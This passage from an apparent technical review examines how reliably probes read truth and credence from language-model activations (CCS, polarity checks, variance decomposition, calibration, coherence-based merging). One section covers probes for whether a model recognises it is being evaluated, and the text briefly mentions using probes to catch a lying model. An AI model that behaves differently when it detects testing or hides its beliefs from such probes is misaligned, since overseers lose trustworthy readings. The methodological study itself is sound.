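Negation should change the reading by a known amount, from p to 1 − p. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, proposed a test for this called polarity-aware CCS, or PA-CCS. They take a statement A and its opposite B, add "Yes" or "No" to each, and apply a CCS probe to all four texts. Let a⁺ and a⁻ be the probabilities for A with "Yes" and "No", and b⁺ and b⁻ those for B. The contradiction index is

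CI = a⁺b⁺ + a⁻b⁻.

It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The second measure, polar consistency, checks whether accepting A goes with rejecting B:

PC = ½[(a⁺ − b⁻)² + (a⁻ − b⁺)²] · sign(a⁺ − b⁺) · sign(b⁻ − a⁻).

It is close to zero when the probabilities match as they should, and negative when the "Yes" texts favour one statement and the "No" texts favour the other. The first three rows of the table are examples from the paper.

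| a⁺ | a⁻ | b⁺ | b⁻ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first two rows give opposite verdicts but have almost the same PC and CI, so the measures can't show which statement is true. The last row shows that CI also penalises uncertainty. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything is perfectly coherent but gets a CI of 0.5.

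Sadiekh and colleagues applied the test to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One dataset contains only pairs that differ by a negation, and another also includes pairs that express opposite views in different words. In the larger models, average scores differed little between these datasets, by 0.030 for PC and 0.073 for CI. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the scores much more, by 0.274 and 0.322. This suggests that the probes respond to the meaning of "not" rather than just to an extra word.

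The evidence about truth probes is indirect, because the statements in these pairs are harmful or safe claims, mostly about social groups, rather than true or false facts. The differences are also between averages over many statements and layers, so two phrasings could have the same average CI even if the probabilities for individual statements differed a lot between them.

### Splitting the variance

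Experiments that change one thing at a time can't show how much of a reading comes from the model and how much from the prompt. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a method for separating such influences. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to exam marking, where a mark can depend on the student (the "object of measurement") and also on the rater and the task (the "facets").

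A facet can affect the results in two ways. A strict rater who takes five marks off every essay lowers all the marks but leaves the ranking unchanged, which statisticians call a main effect. A rater who prefers short essays changes the ranking, because the effect depends on who wrote the essay. This is called an interaction. If every rater marks every essay (a crossed design), an analyst can estimate the variance due to each effect.

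*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applies this method to probes for whether a model is aware of being evaluated, rather than probes for truth. Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired each test introduction with each ordinary one, making 36 pairs. The task was the same in each pair. Each pair gave a mass-mean direction, which is the average activation with the test introduction minus the average with the ordinary one.

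The direction depended far more on the pair of introductions than on the tasks. Across ten models, directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs.

Noël then scored each direction on 400 prompts by the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Other researchers had used such scores to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Among four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the pair of introductions. It was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for 15. Each pair gave a similar trend on separate halves of the scoring prompts, so the variation was not just noise from having only four models.

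Only 0.8% of the variance in these scores was due to the model. The share was larger in two other model families, but still small.

| Family | Number of models | Variance due to the model | Introduction–model interaction relative to item–model interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 0.8% | 13.4 times |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 3.2% | 7.7 times |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 13.1% | 2.1 times |

The last column explains why more prompts help where more test items do not. For k pairs of introductions and n blocks of items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

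Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/kn).

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw and σ²_mi are the variances from the model's interactions with the introductions and with the items, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means the design would always rank the models the same way, and researchers often aim for 0.80. Increasing n doesn't reduce σ²_mw, the largest source of error here. For the Qwen2.5 models, one pair of introductions gives a reliability of 0.018, and unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited pairs with the original items would raise it to 0.541. If the models differed as much as published scores suggest, about nine pairs would reach 0.80.

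These estimates are rough because each family has so few models. The prompt's share also depends on how different the prompts are. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) used the same theory with three common prompting strategies and found that the prompt contributed little variance compared with other sources.

There is also reason to expect truth probes to depend less on the prompt than Noël's did. In Noël's design, the two classes differ only in their introductions, so any peculiarity in the wording of those introductions becomes part of the direction. A truth probe compares true and false statements in the same template, so whatever the template adds to both cancels out. The results of Poulis and colleagues show that the template still has some influence.

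### A crossed design for truth probes

A similar experiment on truth would put the same statements through every combination of model, template, layer and probe family. The experimenter would train each probe on a common set of labelled statements, calibrate it on a second set, and record its scores on a third. The experimenter should also vary parts of the template separately. For example, crossing four prefixes with the presence or absence of "Answer:" would include the combination that Poulis and colleagues left out. Noël found that treating the 36 pairs as unrelated prompts, rather than as combinations of six and six, inflated the estimated reliability from 0.257 to 0.629.

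The variance components would then correspond to the kinds of disagreement between readouts. If the template has a main effect, it raises or lowers all the scores together, which changes the probabilities and perhaps the verdicts but not the ranking. If the template interacts with the statement, different templates can rank the statements differently.

Accurate readouts agree partly because they all separate true statements from false ones. The analysis should therefore measure agreement within each group, for example by checking whether readouts give higher credences to the same true statements.

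Even that agreement could come from the statements and not the model, since some facts are better known than others to every model. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) deals with a similar problem in research on AI preferences. It compares how much models differ in their ordering of outcomes with how much each model's ordering changes with the measuring instrument. For truth probes, the equivalent ratio would be

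R = σ²_msr / (σ²_msr + σ²_ms),

where σ²_ms is the variance in how particular models score particular statements, whatever the readout, and σ²_msr is the part that also depends on the readout. If R is close to 1, the scores describe a combination of model and readout more than they describe the model.

Suppose that only the template varies and that, among true statements, σ²_ms is 1 and σ²_msr is 3. R is then 0.75, and a single template has a reliability of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Averaging the scores over 12 templates would raise the reliability to 1/(1 + 3/12) = 0.80. Testing more statements would give a better estimate of these variances, but it would not make the reading for Surat more reliable.

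This formula measures only whether templates rank the scores in the same order. A credence is an absolute level, so its reliability also depends on how much each template raises or lowers scores on average (the template's main effect). Reaching a reliability of 0.80 could therefore take more templates than the formula gives.

Averaging readings across templates makes sense only if the templates ask for the same thing. An experimenter can treat ten paraphrases of a question as a sample of the many ways to ask it. Layers are not interchangeable like this, and a bare sentence may not be interchangeable with a question followed by "Answer:". If the readings from those two prompts differ consistently, the experimenter should report them separately, because their average may not correspond to anything in the model.

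## Can accuracy, calibration or generality choose one readout?

To choose between readouts that disagree, an experimenter needs a standard that one of them meets better than the rest. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling something inside a language model a belief:

- Accuracy. The decoded beliefs should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.

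- Coherence. Decoded credences should roughly obey the laws of probability, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change them.

- Uniformity. The same decoding method should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.

- Use. The model should rely on the representation, as a believer relies on a belief, to work out what to output.

All four standards come in degrees. Accuracy and uniformity are the easiest to apply because an experimenter needs only labelled statements to test them. Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy because beliefs are only worth attributing to a model if they help explain its success, and true beliefs do this best. They considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

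### The best case for accuracy

A common measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, which penalises a probability p by (1 − p)² if the statement is true and by p² if it is false. Suppose 70% of the statements with a certain activation are true. A probe that gives them all the probability p has an average penalty of

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²,

which is lowest at p = 0.7. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the actual probability always has a lower expected penalty than any other number. The logarithmic penalty used in logistic regression is also strictly proper. The plain distance between p and the truth is not. In this example its average is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so it rewards overconfidence.

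The same reasoning applies to every activation. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, state the general result for the Brier score: no predictor does better than the true conditional probability. For probes, this is

p*(h) = P(the statement is true | its activation is h).

Once the experimenter has fixed the template, layer, token position and population of statements, p* minimises the expected penalty under every strictly proper scoring rule. Any other function that does so differs from p* only on activations that never occur. There is therefore a single most accurate readout, whichever of these rules the experimenter uses to define accuracy.

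Comparing expected penalties settles some disagreements that calibration leaves open. In the earlier example with two-number activations, the plain mass-mean probe gave 0.40 after Platt scaling and the covariance-corrected one gave 0.62. Both were perfectly calibrated, but only 0.62 equals p*, so the corrected probe has the lower expected penalty.

### The reference-class problem

That single best answer changes whenever one of the fixed items changes. Half the statements in the two-number example were true, but nothing about the model makes that the right proportion. If the population had four true statements for every false one, and the activations within each class varied as before, the odds of truth would be four times as high. The optimal probability would then rise from 0.62 to 0.87, even though the model, the statement and the activation were the same.

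This is the reference-class problem. Roth and colleagues illustrate it with the probability that Alice will die within a year. An insurer could estimate it from people of her age, people with her blood pressure or people with her job, and would get a different answer from each group. "Surat is in India" also belongs to many groups, including statements about cities, statements about India and short sentences without a negation. The share of true statements among those with similar activations may differ from group to group.

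Changing the layer changes the information the probability is based on. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, argues that a probability for a single case is always relative to a body of information, and that probabilities based on more information average to those based on less. Suppose a probe on layer 12 gives 0.6 to a group of statements. A probe that reads layers 12 and 20 together might give 0.9 to half of them and 0.3 to the other half. Each probe can be optimal for the information it uses.

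Dawid recommends using the more detailed information when it is available. For a language model, this would mean giving the probe every layer and every token, since the experimenter has access to all of them. But following this advice as far as possible removes the uncertainty that a credence is supposed to express.

### Why the perfect probe is never unsure

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, under standard assumptions about architecture and training, different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. In billions of tests on six models, they also found no two prompts with the same activation. So the last-token activation contains enough information, in principle, to identify the exact prompt.

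"The city of Surat is in India" is true every time it appears. If the activation identifies the sentence, then p*, the probability that the sentence is true given its activation, is 1. Likewise, p* is 0 or 1 for any statement with a fixed truth value, however unsure the model is. It can be between 0 and 1 only for sentences such as "It is raining in Paris", which are true on some occasions and false on others.

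Nobody could train this perfect probe, because it would amount to a complete list of which statements are true. Real probes give intermediate values because they treat different statements as alike. A linear probe, for example, gives the same probability to all activations with the same score, even if they differ in other directions. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that all probabilities work this way: a prediction method first simplifies the situation and then turns the simplified version into a number.

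If a calibrated probe gives the statement about Surat a probability of 0.80, then 80% of the statements to which it gives that probability are true. A more flexible probe could separate some of the true statements from the false ones and, with enough data, would move their probabilities closer to 0 or 1. We can use accuracy to choose the best linear probe for a given population, but accuracy gives us no reason to consider only linear probes. The remaining uncertainty partly reflects the limits of the probe and its training data.

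### Accurate about the world, wrong about the model

Strictly proper scoring rules can reveal what a person believes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a payment of $1 − (1 − x)² if a claim is true and $1 − x² if it is false, where x is the credence the person announces. Someone with a credence of 0.9 expects to earn most by announcing 0.9, even if the claim is false. This works because the person chooses x based on their own beliefs, whereas an optimiser that trains a probe adjusts the probe's outputs to fit the truth labels.

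When a model is mistaken, judging probes by accuracy can favour one that misreports the model's credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that correctly reports this credence gets a Brier penalty of 0.81. Another probe might detect from the activations that the claim is a common misconception, even if the model does not treat the claim as false, and return 0.1. Its penalty is 0.01, so it scores better than the probe that reported the model's credence correctly.

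Herrmann and Levinstein would test accuracy only on settled questions that the model should get right. This avoids penalising a probe for reporting the model's errors, but on such questions a probe for truth and a probe for belief give much the same results. A probe for claims that are true and easy to check online, or true and believed by most Westerners, might also give similar results. Herrmann and Levinstein cite truth probes by Azaria and Mitchell that were trained without negated sentences. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negations.

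Their standard requires only reasonable accuracy, so an experimenter need not keep the probe with the best score. This requirement can rule out a readout that classifies "Paris is a city in Australia" as true, but many readouts will pass.

### Two calibrated readouts can disagree

Calibration looks more promising as a test of probabilities, because it compares them directly with frequencies. Höltgen calls predictions calibrated on a set of events if the predicted probabilities add up to the number of those events that happen. The usual definition requires this for each group of events with the same predicted probability.

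Suppose that half of 100 statements are true. Readout A gives 0.5 to all of them. Readout B gives 0.9 to 50 statements, of which 45 are true, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 5 are true. Both readouts are perfectly calibrated, but if "Surat is in India" is in the group B rates 0.9, A still gives it 0.5.

B has the better Brier score, with an average penalty of 0.09 against 0.25 for A. B is also sharper, meaning its probabilities separate likely truths from unlikely ones. A would also fail a stricter form of calibration, because it gives 0.5 to a group in which 90% of the statements are true.

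Hu (2024) points out in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that for any imperfect predictor, one can define a group containing only the cases it gets wrong. Only a perfect predictor is therefore calibrated in every group. An experimenter can require calibration in more groups, such as negated statements or statements about small cities, but must either choose which groups matter or demand probabilities of 0 and 1. Choosing the groups brings back the reference-class problem.

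Another readout, C, also gives 0.9 to 50 statements, 45 of them true, but its 50 are not the same as B's. C is as well calibrated as B and has the same Brier score, yet the two can disagree on up to 20 statements, with one giving 0.9 and the other 0.1.

### Reconciling two readouts

Roth and colleagues show that B and C need not remain in this stalemate. If two predictors often disagree, their disagreements can be used to improve at least one of them. The procedure, called Reconcile, has four steps:

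1. Find the cases where the predictors differ by more than a chosen amount ε. Stop if these make up less than a chosen share α of all cases.

2. Divide them into cases where the first predictor is higher and cases where the second is higher.

3. In each group, compare each predictor's average with the share of cases that turn out true. The two averages differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is off by more than ε/2.

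4. Take the largest error, allowing for the size of the group, and shift that predictor's values in that group by the size of the error. Then start again.

The table applies this to B and C when they disagree on 20 statements.

| Group | Statements | True | B | C | Both afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 40 | 40 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B higher | 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C higher | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
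| Both low | 40 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Half the statements in each disputed group are true, so B and C are each off by 0.4 in both groups. Correcting these four errors makes B and C agree fully and lowers each one's Brier score from 0.09 to 0.058.

In general, each correction lowers one predictor's Brier score by at least αε²/16. The score can't fall below zero, so the procedure must end, and the two predictors then differ by more than ε in less than a fraction α of cases. The predictors don't have to read the same activations, so an experimenter could reconcile probes from different layers or templates. A corrected probe is usually no longer linear, because it consists of the original probe and a set of exceptions. Roth and colleagues argue that predictive multiplicity arises only because researchers restrict themselves to one class of models, such as linear ones.

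The corrections require new labelled data that neither predictor was trained on. The amount is large by the standards of probing, though Roth and colleagues consider it small. Their bound requires several million labelled statements to guarantee with 95% confidence that two readouts differ by more than 0.2 on fewer than 20% of new statements. By comparison, Poulis and colleagues had 1,594 city sentences. The bound covers the worst case, so less data may be enough in practice. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) tested a version of the procedure that checks each correction on held-out data. It often brought disagreement close to zero while accuracy remained competitive.

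Reconcile guarantees that the readouts agree on nearly all statements, but not that they are accurate. In the table, both readouts still give 0.9 to 40 statements that are all true, because Reconcile only corrects disagreements. The few disagreements that remain can also matter. Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who gets little comfort from learning that two models agree about 99% of people if the models disagree about him. Roth and colleagues reply that such cases are rare enough for experts to examine individually. An investigator who suspects a model of lying has the same problem if the suspicious assertion is one of the few on which the readouts still differ.

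Even if the readouts agreed completely, that would not show that they had found the model's credence. Reconcile, like Platt scaling, moves readouts towards the labels, so it would change an overconfident readout even if the readout accurately reported the model's own overconfidence.

The procedure would just as readily bring readouts from two different models, or one readout and a human expert's forecasts, into close agreement about which statements are likely to be true, even if their beliefs were very different. To reconcile readouts of a model's credence, an experimenter would need labels that recorded the credence itself, which is what the probe was supposed to supply.

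### Does one direction work for every task?

A readout that works on many subjects meets the standard of uniformity better than one that works only on cities. Herrmann and Levinstein value uniformity because nobody knows the answer to many of the most interesting questions, such as whether string theory is correct. A probe that works on every subject where researchers can check it is a better guide to what a model believes about subjects where they can't.

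Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found little sign of such a probe. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model marked the answers, and they trained a logistic regression probe to predict the mark from an activation at the end of the answer.

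Probes trained on one dataset usually did much worse on the others, except when the datasets were similar, like the trivia collections TriviaQA and NQ. The cosine similarity between probe directions was mostly below 0.5, but above 0.7 for that pair. Azizian and colleagues also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. For most pairs of datasets, the remaining weights overlapped by less than 15%.

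"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and probes at wide angles can still give similar scores. The failed transfer is better evidence, but it concerns whether the model's own answers are correct. A model may have equal credence in its right and wrong answers, so the probe could be detecting signs that a question was hard. Those signs may well differ between biology and arithmetic even if the model represents truth in the same way for both.

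Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, avoided this problem by supplying the candidate answers. They computed a direction for each of three benchmarks from the average difference between correct and incorrect answers: ARC, which has science questions; MMLU, which covers school and university subjects; and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. In two small models, the three directions were almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. In a third, they were partly aligned. The ARC direction still helped pick out correct answers in related MMLU subjects but failed on TruthfulQA, so the angles alone don't explain which transfers work.

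A single direction can work for several tasks even when a probe trained on one of them transfers poorly, as Ying and colleagues showed with their jointly trained probe. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, it did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that, for supplied answers, probes trained on a single dataset had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on others, while joint training raised the range to 0.73 to 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

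A joint probe can succeed even if the model has no common truth signal. Suppose the first number in an activation encodes whether a statement about cities is true and is always zero for sums, while the second encodes whether a sum is correct and is always zero for statements about cities. A probe with weights (1, 1) then classifies both kinds of statement correctly by adding two separate signals. Something like this may have happened in the experiments of Azizian and colleagues, where adding up the weights of the seven specialised probes worked about as well as training a joint one.

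The joint probe's success also depends on which tasks are in its training set. When Azizian and colleagues trained it on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, performance fell substantially, and no weighted combination of the six specialised directions matched a probe trained on the seventh. This seriously limits its use for questions with unknown answers, since nobody can add them to the training set.

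Most of these results concern ranking, and a probe that ranks answers well in every subject may still need a different threshold in each. At their default threshold, the probes trained on several other tasks accepted 34% of the incorrect answers in a new task on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Calibrating the probe separately for each subject could correct this, but it would make the readout less uniform, because each subject would then have its own decoding method.

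Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement, and what satisfies it depends on the tools researchers have. A theory that predicted which layer to read for each kind of statement could count as uniform even if it used many layers. They also allow that a model might track truth in several separate ways. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal representation of them.

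## Do the laws of probability pick out one readout?

The laws of probability rule out some combinations of credences. A credence of 0.8 that Surat is in India requires a credence of 0.2 that it is not, and a credence in "Surat is in India and Paris is in France" can't exceed the credence in either half. Burns and colleagues designed CCS in the hope that such laws could replace truth labels. They reasoned that a model's credences, if it has any, probably obey the laws of probability, and that few other features of its activations do. An experimenter could then find the credences by searching for the function of the activations that obeys the laws.

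Training a probe on truth labels biases its readout towards the facts, even where the model is mistaken. A search for a coherent readout uses no labels, so in principle it could find a false belief as easily as a true one. Coherence is also one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief. But coherence can identify the model's credences only if no other function of the activations is equally coherent.

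### Any yes–no feature can minimise the CCS loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a huge number of other functions satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. That loss requires only that the two probabilities for a contrast pair add up to 1 and lie far from 0.5. Let h be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now define a probe that gives the "Yes" text the probability h and the "No" text the probability 1 − h. Its losses are

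consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = (min{h, 1 − h})² = 0.

The second is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The readout for each question is h, so every way of sorting the questions into two groups can get a perfect score. A hundred questions can be sorted in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, only one of which matches the truth.

A sigmoid never returns exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probes with intermediate probabilities. Given any probe and any target sorting, we can replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe's verdict differs from the target. This flips the verdict but leaves the consistency loss unchanged. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and both sums differ from 1 by 0.1.

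The original confidence loss does change, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it is lower when a probability is near 0 but not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a quirk and use a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.01 for both pairs. With this correction, the new probe has the same loss as the old one but sorts the questions in whatever way the experimenter chose. The theorem allows "true" and "false" to be swapped separately for each question, whereas reversing a whole CCS direction swaps them for all questions at once.

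The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. When the training set has fewer texts than the activations have dimensions, a linear probe can usually sort the texts in almost any way, for the same reason that logistic regression can separate random labels. To sort new questions the same way, the probe needs a feature that is present in the activations. In practice, the outcome depends on which suitable features the model represents and which of them training finds most easily.

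### What CCS finds when the prompt contains a rival

Farquhar and colleagues added rival features of this kind to film-review prompts. They put the word "Banana" or "Shed" at the end, and in some prompts they included an opinion of the review from a character called Alice. CCS often learned these features instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt gave worked examples in which Alice identified the topic of a text, but always answered wrongly when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The final example included no opinion from Alice.

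On Chinchilla-70B, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer for companies. CCS still did fairly well on texts about other topics, so the runs that gave Alice's answer had not simply failed to learn the task. Principal component analysis and k-means were usually right even about companies. They also identified topics correctly when the distractor was a random word, although the same words had misled them on film reviews.

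A probe that relies on "Banana" can satisfy a consistency condition, but it must be reading a combination of the answer and the word. Both texts in a contrast pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected only the word would give them the same probability. To get a low loss, the probe has to give a high probability to "positive" followed by "Banana" and to "negative" followed by "Shed", and a low one to the other two combinations.

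The same reasoning applies to Alice's stated opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the answer repeats the word Alice used. The experiment shows that CCS can find something other than the review's sentiment, but it doesn't show that CCS found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

Evidence also suggests that the consistency condition contributes little even when CCS succeeds. Principal component analysis has no such condition, yet Farquhar and colleagues found that it agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would agree with each other. They cite Scott Emmons's calculation that principal component analysis was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments of Burns and colleagues. Much of CCS's success may come from comparing paired texts, which removes most of what the two texts have in common.

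### Other properties are coherent too

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that coherence can't isolate truth even without a planted distractor. Let x be a statement and B the claim that x is commonly believed. Then

Pr(x and B) + Pr(not x, or not B) = 1.

A probe that returned the first probability for a statement and the second for its negation would have no consistency loss. It would also look accurate on familiar facts, because most people believe them.

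This example is less natural than it looks, because the probe has to read a different property from each text. If it read "true and commonly believed" from both, an obscure truth might get 0.3 and its negation 0, for a consistency loss of 0.49. Another of their examples, "believed by most people", is harder to rule out. On questions where nearly everyone has an opinion and the majority is clear, most people believe either the statement or its negation, so a probe that read this property from both texts would be almost perfectly consistent.

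Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS on simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", using the 60-layer model LLaMA-30B. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At layer 56, the probe's output averaged 0.990 for statements without a negation and 0.012 for those with one, although about half of each kind were true. At layer 52, the probe also had a low loss but picked up some other feature unrelated to truth.

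Subtracting each group's average activation is supposed to prevent a probe from detecting negation. The probes that produced these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units, so they could use differences between the groups that remain after the subtraction. A linear probe is less able to use them. But Levinstein and Herrmann tried a variety of methods and settings and got similar results.

### Do more laws and more statements help?

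CCS uses only one consequence of the laws of probability, the one for a statement and its negation. An experimenter could add others, such as

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe what the complete set of laws requires. Each possible combination of truth values for the statements has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The credence in a statement is the total weight of the combinations in which it is true. A set of credences is coherent exactly when some choice of weights produces it.

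"Paris is in France" and "Surat is in India" are logically independent, because logic alone allows all four combinations of truth values. The probabilities assigned to those combinations can therefore produce any pair of credences in the two statements. The table shows two readouts that disagree about Surat but obey every law of probability.

| Statement | Readout A | Readout B |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.95 | 0.95 |
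| Surat is in India | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Surat is not in India | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Both cities are in the countries named | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| At least one of them is | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Adding more compound statements would not settle the disagreement, because each readout's weights could be extended to cover them without changing its credence in "Surat is in India". Facts about meaning add some constraints. A city can't be in two countries at once, so the credences that Surat is in India and that it is in Brazil can't add up to more than 1. But an atlas that consistently placed Surat in Brazil would satisfy this constraint as well as an accurate one.

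More laws do help rule out features unrelated to a statement's meaning. Suppose a feature assigns 0 or 1 at random to A, to B and to "A and B". Only four of the eight possible results are coherent: 1, 1, 1; 1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0; and 0, 0, 0. The feature has a 50% chance of passing one such test but only about a 0.1% chance of passing ten separate ones. A feature that detects random words like "Banana" would also soon fail if the experimenter assigned the words separately to each statement and compound.

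The beliefs of a character or a group are much harder to rule out. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent what other people believe, because this helps to predict what those people write. If a model represents a consistent flat-earther, that person's credences may obey every law the experimenter can test. Burns had suggested that such features would be few enough for researchers to list them and work out which one was the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because text on the internet reflects many superstitions and the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Nobody has counted these features, but researchers would need some test other than coherence to choose from even a short list.

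The model's own credences may also break the laws of probability. People's credences often do, and training a language model to predict text does not directly require coherence. If a model has a credence of 0.7 in a statement and 0.5 in its negation, a perfectly coherent readout is wrong about at least one of them. Choosing the most coherent readout could then mean choosing a representation of someone else's beliefs because they are more coherent than the model's own.

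### Merging readings into one credence

Hess and Levine propose using coherence to combine readouts instead of choosing one. For a list of readings q, they define the incoherence as the smallest total difference between q and any coherent list p:

L*(q) = min Σᵢ ℓ(pᵢ, qᵢ).

Here ℓ measures how far one probability is from another. With ℓ = 2(p − q)², the formula for a statement and its negation gives exactly the CCS consistency loss. If the statement gets 0.8 and its negation 0.4, the nearest coherent pair is 0.7 and 0.3, and the incoherence is 0.04.

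Hess and Levine suggest training a separate probe at each of several layers and giving each probe several phrasings of a statement and of its negation. Four layers, five phrasings and their negations would give 40 readings of one claim. Training would minimise the joint incoherence of all 40, plus a penalty for uninformative answers. They think of each probe as capturing one of the model's internal rules of thumb. If the trained probes nearly agree, the model might count as having a belief about the claim. If they don't, the model may have no belief, or the probes may have missed the right rules.

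This is a stricter test than CCS, because a feature has to be readable at every layer and stay the same under every change of wording. But it has the same gap, since the joint incoherence is zero for any h if every probe returns h for all phrasings of a claim and 1 − h for all its negations. Agreement is also weaker evidence of a shared belief when the experimenter has trained the probes to agree.

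The joint loss can also make the probes overconfident. Hess and Levine calculate that if a statement and its negation have independent random errors in their scores, with standard deviation S, the expected incoherence is about

S²p(1 − p)/2

when ℓ is a binary Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities. With S = 0.5, this is 0.031 at p = 0.5 and 0.011 at p = 0.9. A probe can therefore lower its loss by moving towards 0 or 1, even without the confidence term used in CCS. The reason is that the sigmoid is flatter at the extremes, where errors in the score have less effect on the probability.

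Some disagreement may remain after training. Hess and Levine prove that for a given ℓ, there is exactly one nearest coherent list, provided at least one coherent list has a finite loss. If two coherent lists tied for nearest, the list halfway between them would also be coherent. Hess and Levine's conditions on ℓ make the loss strictly convex, so the halfway list would be nearer than either, which is a contradiction.

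The answer is unique only once ℓ is fixed. Suppose three readouts give one statement 0.6, 0.7 and 0.99. A coherent list has to give the same probability three times. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so it provides two versions of ℓ. One leads to the ordinary average of the probabilities:

(0.6 + 0.7 + 0.99)/3 = 0.76.

The second method takes the geometric mean of the odds. Readings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.99 have odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 99, and the cube root of their product is 7.02, which corresponds to a probability of 7.02/8.02 = 0.88. The choice of method can change whether the merged credence is above 0.5. Readings of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.02 merge to 0.51 by the first method, which averages the probabilities, and to 0.37 by the second.

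The ordinary average is the maximum-likelihood estimate if each reading is a frequency that a different observer counted in an equal number of independent trials. Layers of one model don't fit this description, because each builds on the activations of the one before. A theorem by Predd and colleagues, which Hess and Levine apply to logarithmic penalties, supports the geometric mean. The theorem guarantees that replacing the incoherent readings with the merged value lowers the total penalty whether the statement is true or false. In this example, though, the ordinary average also lowers the penalty in both cases.

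| Three readings | Total penalty if true | Total penalty if false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7 and 0.99 | 0.88 | 6.73 |
| 0.88 each (geometric mean of odds) | 0.40 | 6.25 |
| 0.76 each (average) | 0.81 | 4.32 |

Both merged values have a lower penalty than the original readings, whether the statement is true or false. Of the two, the geometric mean has the lower penalty if the statement is true, and the average has the lower one if it is false. The guarantee is therefore a reason to merge the readings, but it doesn't determine which merged value to use.

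The result also depends on which readouts the experimenter includes. If a neighbouring layer also gives 0.99, the average rises from 0.76 to 0.82 and the geometric mean from 0.88 to 0.93, even though the extra layer may contain almost no new information. Weighting the readouts could correct for this, but the laws of probability don't determine the weights.

### Recovering the probabilities of dice rolls

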